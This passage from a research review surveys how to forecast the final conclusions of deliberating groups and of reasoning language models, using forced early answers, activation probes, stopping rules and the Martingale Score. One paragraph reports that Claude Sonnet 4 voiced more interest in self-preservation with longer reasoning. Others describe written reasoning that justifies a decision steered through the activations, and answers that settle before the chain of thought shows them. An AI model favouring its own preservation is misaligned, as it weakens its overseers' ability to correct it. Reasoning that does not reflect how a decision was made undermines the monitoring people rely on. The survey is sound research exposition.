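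Simulated groups may also begin with too little disagreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 five-agent discussions of 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents' views were about a third as diverse as those of real assembly members. The agents also moved further apart as they deliberated, whereas real members typically moved closer together. This doesn't contradict Shao's result, since agents can agree on the answer to a puzzle and still diverge on dozens of survey questions about policy.

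Some work trains on individual people. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write the critique that a particular participant would give of a draft group statement. This predicts one step of a deliberation rather than its conclusion. A more direct attempt could use the data from *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which links transcripts from an online deliberative poll to the participants' answers before and after it. Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small real poll first and using it to correct the simulated shifts, another way of using a few slow answers to adjust many quick ones.

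### When nobody has a slow answer

All of these predictions could be scored because somebody had finished deliberating. To see what the slow answers contribute, take a simple rule for turning a quick probability into a prediction of the slow one:

predicted slow answer = 0.5 + *b* × (quick answer − 0.5).

If *b* is 1, the rule copies the quick answer. If *b* is 1.5, a quick 60 per cent becomes 65, because people tend to grow more confident with further thought. A negative *b* means that further thought usually reverses a first impression. Without any slow answers, even a million quick ones can't be used to estimate *b*, because every value fits the data equally well. A few dozen slow answers would give a rough value, so keeping 3 per cent of them, as in the 2018 experiment, is very different from keeping none.

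One could estimate *b* from shorter deliberations and assume that it carries over to longer ones. One could test part of this assumption by learning to predict week-long deliberations from one-day ones, then running some of the week-long ones. But each such test covers only the next increase in length. A three-day poll is 540 times as long as the eight minutes that ThinkAgain allowed for a political statement, and the thousand-year panel would be more than 120,000 times as long as the poll. The pilot gives reason for caution, because the trend over nine minutes for political statements gave little indication of what professional fact-checkers would conclude.

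The idealized panel also differs in kind from the processes that produced these labels. Real participants get bored, stop before the deadline or never say a word, and a predictor that learns from them will learn those habits too. The panel's designers will presumably want to exclude some of these habits, but no record of real deliberations can show what the panel would have concluded without them.

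## Reasoning models stopped before they finish

Asking a person for an interim answer can change their final one. Someone who has just said 60 per cent may spend the rest of the session defending it. This problem doesn't arise with reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before answering. A researcher can save a finished chain, cut off a copy of it after any sentence, and make the model answer from there. This can't affect the original run, which is already complete.

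The output here is the model's final answer, and a truncated reflection is a chain of reasoning stopped early. As with the idealized panel, the starting state determines the result if it includes the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. A full run takes minutes, so researchers can collect thousands and check their estimates against the actual answers.

### Two ways to score an interrupted answer

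Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, split each reasoning chain into sentences. They gave the model the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, each time adding the marker that ends the reasoning so that the model had to answer immediately. A forced answer can be compared with the model's final answer or with the correct answer, and the two comparisons can disagree. When asked who voiced Nala in *The Lion King*, one model considered the correct answer, Moira Kelly, but rejected it and settled on Julie Kavner. A forced answer of "Moira Kelly" would have been correct but would not have matched the model's final answer.

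Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, counted how often this happens. They saved 3,420 chains in which two small reasoning models worked on competition mathematics, and forced answers at regular intervals. One of their rules stopped a chain once twelve forced answers in a row agreed. In 216 of its 2,045 stops, the answer differed from the one the model eventually gave:

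- In 155 cases, the early answer was wrong and the final one was right.
- In 45, both were wrong.
- In 16, the early answer was right and the final one was wrong.

Someone who wants correct mathematics would count the last 16 as successes, but an agent that has agreed to treat the model's final answer as authoritative must count all 216 as errors.

### How early the final answer appears

Liu and Wang measured the fraction of a reasoning chain after which a model's forced answer stopped changing. If the answer settles at the seventh of ten sentences, the fraction is 0.7. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the fractions clustered near 0 on simple factual questions, around 0.8 on school and competition mathematics, and near 0.9 on graduate-level science and the hardest contest problems. Larger models generally settled earlier.

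*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers settle much earlier. Across four kinds of task, the forced answer of a small model, Qwen3-4B, changed in only 32 per cent of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. The low percentage is partly due to the choice of tasks. The answer changed in about half of the multiple-choice questions, but almost never when the model had to choose a tool from a list.

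Researchers can also try to read the answer directly from the network. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which are much larger than most models in these experiments. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probes predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning. A second model that read only the chain of thought couldn't identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually, at about the same rate as the second model.

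Some decisions form very late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can act or abstain. Probes at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for a baseline that used only the text. At the end of the reasoning, the probes scored 0.976. An observer of those models would have learned almost nothing for most of the deliberation, much as with the parity of the panel's considerations. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found gradual progress on school mathematics in two small Qwen 2.5 models. The models had the right answer after the first step on fewer than 5 per cent of the problems they eventually got right.

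### Recognizing that an answer has settled

Liu and Wang's ratio can be calculated only after the chain has ended, but an agent has to decide when to stop while the chain is still running. An obvious rule is to stop once several forced answers in a row agree, which is a practical version of Christiano's suggestion to stop when one can expect the deliberation to have converged. The table shows how this rule performed in the experiment by Mo and colleagues. The savings are net of the tokens used to force answers.

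| Agreeing answers required | Stops at an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Requiring more agreement lowers the error rate at first, but the rate levels off near 7 per cent, by which point the rule saves very few tokens. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule, and none met any of the three standards they had set in advance. The best version that saved 30 per cent of the tokens lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points.

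The twelve forced answers all come from one chain of thought, so an early mistake can affect all of them. Agreement among twelve separately written chains would be better evidence. The same weakness applies to a panel that votes every year and gets the same result each time.

Another rule did better. It stops the model at a natural break in its reasoning if the model is confident in a trial answer. In the same tests it saved 32 per cent of the tokens and lost 2.75 points of accuracy, and a stricter setting saved 28 per cent and lost only a third of a point. But a stopping rule that works on one set of problems can apparently fail on a harder one. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested a confidence rule on olympiad problems and found high failure rates even when the rule required 93 to 97 per cent confidence.

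### Forecasts made before the reasoning starts

The simplest forecast of a model's final answer is the answer it gives without reasoning. In the experiment by Datta and colleagues, the answer never changed in 68 per cent of cases, so this forecast would have been right at least that often. The 2018 study of human judgments lacked this baseline.

Probes can sometimes predict a model's decision from its activations before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a simple probe to predict with high confidence whether a model would decide to call an external tool, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. They then altered the activations in the direction the probe had identified. This reversed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified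 the new decision. The early signal therefore seems to help cause the decision.

Forecasts like these are most accurate when the reasoning has little effect on the answer. On the graduate-level science questions, where the chain of thought helped the model answer, the forecasts by Boppana and colleagues started near chance accuracy.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the next answer a model proposed in its reasoning would be right. For one small model on competition mathematics, the predictions were 65 per cent accurate a tenth of the way towards that answer, 69 per cent halfway and 79 per cent at the end. About 77 per cent of the model's proposed answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe was at the end. The probe was better at ranking answers. Given one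 right answer and one wrong one, it scored the right one higher about 84 per cent of the time.

The probe was also well calibrated on problems like those it had trained on, with an average gap of 0.03 between its probabilities and the actual frequencies. On AIME, a harder contest, the gap grew to 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on earlier AIME problems. The original probe still ranked AIME answers fairly well, at 76 per cent. The test included only 30 problems, but an agent would be doing something similar if it calibrated its estimates on one-year panels and then applied them to a thousand-year one.

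The probes in *Reasoning Theater* transferred better. Boppana and colleagues trained them on MMLU-Redux and used them to decide when to stop on GPQA-Diamond, which saved 30 per cent of the tokens with similar accuracy. One possible reason is that they predicted which option the model would choose, which is also what the agent needs to predict. Probes that predict whether the model will be right may transfer worse, because how often it is right depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions.

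### A regression test for predictable revisions

If a reasoner obeys iterated expectations, nobody can use its current belief to predict whether its next revision will be up or down. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that doesn't need correct answers. They collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit the line

change in belief = *a* + *M* × earlier belief.

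The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. For an ideal reasoner it should be 0, apart from sampling error. Suppose a model's beliefs over many questions changed like this:

| Earlier belief | Average later belief | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

Each increase of 0.2 in the earlier belief adds 0.04 to the change, so *M* is 0.2. The model tends to become more convinced of whichever side it starts on. The test shows that the earlier and later beliefs are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. The model may have been underconfident at 0.8, or its reasoning may have made it overconfident at 0.86.

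A negative slope is also a violation. For the forecaster who didn't know about the cancelling considerations, the running sum shrinks by half on average between steps 50 and 75, which gives a slope of −0.5. The test based on movement size missed this mistake, but the regression detects it given records of enough deliberations. The slope alone can miss other mistakes, so one also has to look at *a*. If every belief rose by 0.1, *M* would be 0 even though the revisions were perfectly predictable.

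### Opinions that harden

He and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, under three sets of instructions. The models forecast real events, judged whether a conference should accept a paper, and assessed contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their views. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

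When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three exceptions were all for paper reviews in which the model was instructed to argue only for its initial view. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the contested opinions. For the same model and instructions, the score was always higher for the opinions than for the forecasts.

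These scores are for a single step, and the effect can accumulate. A belief that starts at 0.6 and drifts away from 0.5 at the average rate would reach about 0.62 after five steps for a forecast and 0.66 for a contested opinion. On forecasts, where the correct answers eventually became known, higher scores were associated with larger squared errors. Setups with scores around 0.04 did worse than always answering 50 per cent.

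In mathematics, most of the revisions that Mo and colleagues caught by stopping early would have corrected mistakes. Contested opinions have no answer key, and the typical revision to them strengthened the initial view. The two experiments measured different things, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a reflection about values would have more in common with the contested opinions. When reasoning strengthens the initial view, an agent can more easily estimate the final opinion, because it can start from the first opinion and move it further in the same direction. But people also have less reason to treat the final opinion as authoritative, since the extra reasoning did little more than amplify the first one.

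Having two copies of the model debate opposite sides reduced the effect. Forecast scores then averaged about −0.01, and none of the 18 was statistically distinguishable from 0. Scores for contested opinions averaged about 0.07. Alternating critics and defenders similarly steadied the reasoner who updated on proofs.

One reason to be cautious about the size of these scores is that the judging model gave its own probability after reading the reasoning, as an outside observer. A model's one-sided arguments may persuade the judge even if that model's own answer wouldn't have changed. Other judges, including two people, gave similar ratings, but the same arguments could have persuaded them too.

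The second is measurement error, which *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tries to correct in its own version of the test. If a judge misreads a steady belief of 0.6 as 0.7 and then reads it correctly, the belief seems to start high and then fall. Random errors of this kind push the slope down, so the true scores could be higher than the reported ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models broke the same rule outside open-ended arguments, on simple artificial data such as sequences of coin flips.

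### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning usually helps on hard mathematics, but the gains eventually flatten out, as *s1* (2025) shows by plotting accuracy against the number of thinking tokens a model generates. Liu and Wang stopped chains of reasoning once ten forced answers in a row agreed. For their 32-billion-parameter model, this cut accuracy on competition mathematics from 91 to 55 per cent. On factual questions, however, stopping early raised accuracy from 35.0 to 38.4 per cent, because the model sometimes reached a correct answer and then abandoned it as it kept reasoning.

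Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to bring out this kind of failure. In one, a model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probability, and has to count the fruits. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer. It fell to about 80 per cent when the irrelevant material was computer code. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the probability version, and on the code version it improved with longer reasoning when instructed to think more.

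The size of the effect depended on how they varied the length of the reasoning. In one setup they told the model how much to think, and in the other they had it answer each question five times and compared its shorter chains of reasoning with its longer ones. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent as its chains got longer in the second setup, but the first showed no such pattern. The second setup can't show that length causes the errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both setups, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

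The decline occurred on tasks that gave the model something misleading to pursue, but not on standard arithmetic tests, so it isn't a general feature of long reasoning. For example, when models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them to abandon sensible assumptions for plausible but irrelevant factors. Showing them a few worked examples mostly fixed this.

Reasoning for longer can also change a model's answers to questions that have no clearly correct answer. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. If somebody treated that model's reflection as authoritative, the conclusion they accepted would depend on how long they let it reason. An agent estimating the result of the longest run would have to predict this change, whether or not it was an improvement.

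### What a forced answer measures

These experiments all use part of a model's reasoning to try to establish what it would conclude, and they can misjudge when it reached that conclusion. The written chain can lag behind the model's answer, as it did on MMLU-Redux. Forcing an answer can make a model seem to have decided earlier than it did, because it will produce something even if it hasn't settled on anything.

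Mo and colleagues tested for this by asking for the answer in two different ways at the same point in a chain. If the model had already settled on an answer, the wording should have made little difference. The two requests produced different answers 54 per cent of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the time in the final third. They also examined 134 cases in which several forced answers in a row gave the same wrong answer. The model hadn't yet reached any conclusion in 57 per cent of these cases, and had settled on the wrong answer in only 25 per cent. The rest were artefacts of the answer format.

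Probes have a similar problem, because a probe can seem to find a decision when it has only found the next thing the model will write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) could not reproduce the early predictions from *Reasoning Theater* on a much smaller model. When the model was about to mention an option that it would not finally choose, the probe identified that option 79 per cent of the time and the final answer only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The paper doesn't present this as a contradiction of the original result, because its model was smaller and its probe saw less of the text.

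### Smooth averages and runs that reverse

Individual chains are more irregular than averages over many chains suggest. Mo and colleagues followed 1,500 chains from one model on competition mathematics. When three forced answers first agreed, the agreed answer was right 50.5 per cent of the time, and by the end of the reasoning 90.7 per cent of the answers were right. In 736 of the chains, the forced answers at some point agreed on an answer that the model later dropped. About 620 of those chains still ended correctly. In one of them, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46.

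Datta and colleagues also found smaller reversals on multiple-choice and numerical questions, where the forced answer switched away and back within a few sentences about three times per chain. They filtered these out by counting a new answer only after it had lasted several sentences. The filter shows more clearly when the answer settled, but it wouldn't have removed the ten consecutive 37s.

A record of similar chains can still give an agent a calibrated estimate. If the agent stops when three forced answers agree, the table suggests that the model would have gone on to change its answer about one time in three. The agent can't tell from the agreement whether the current chain's answer would change.
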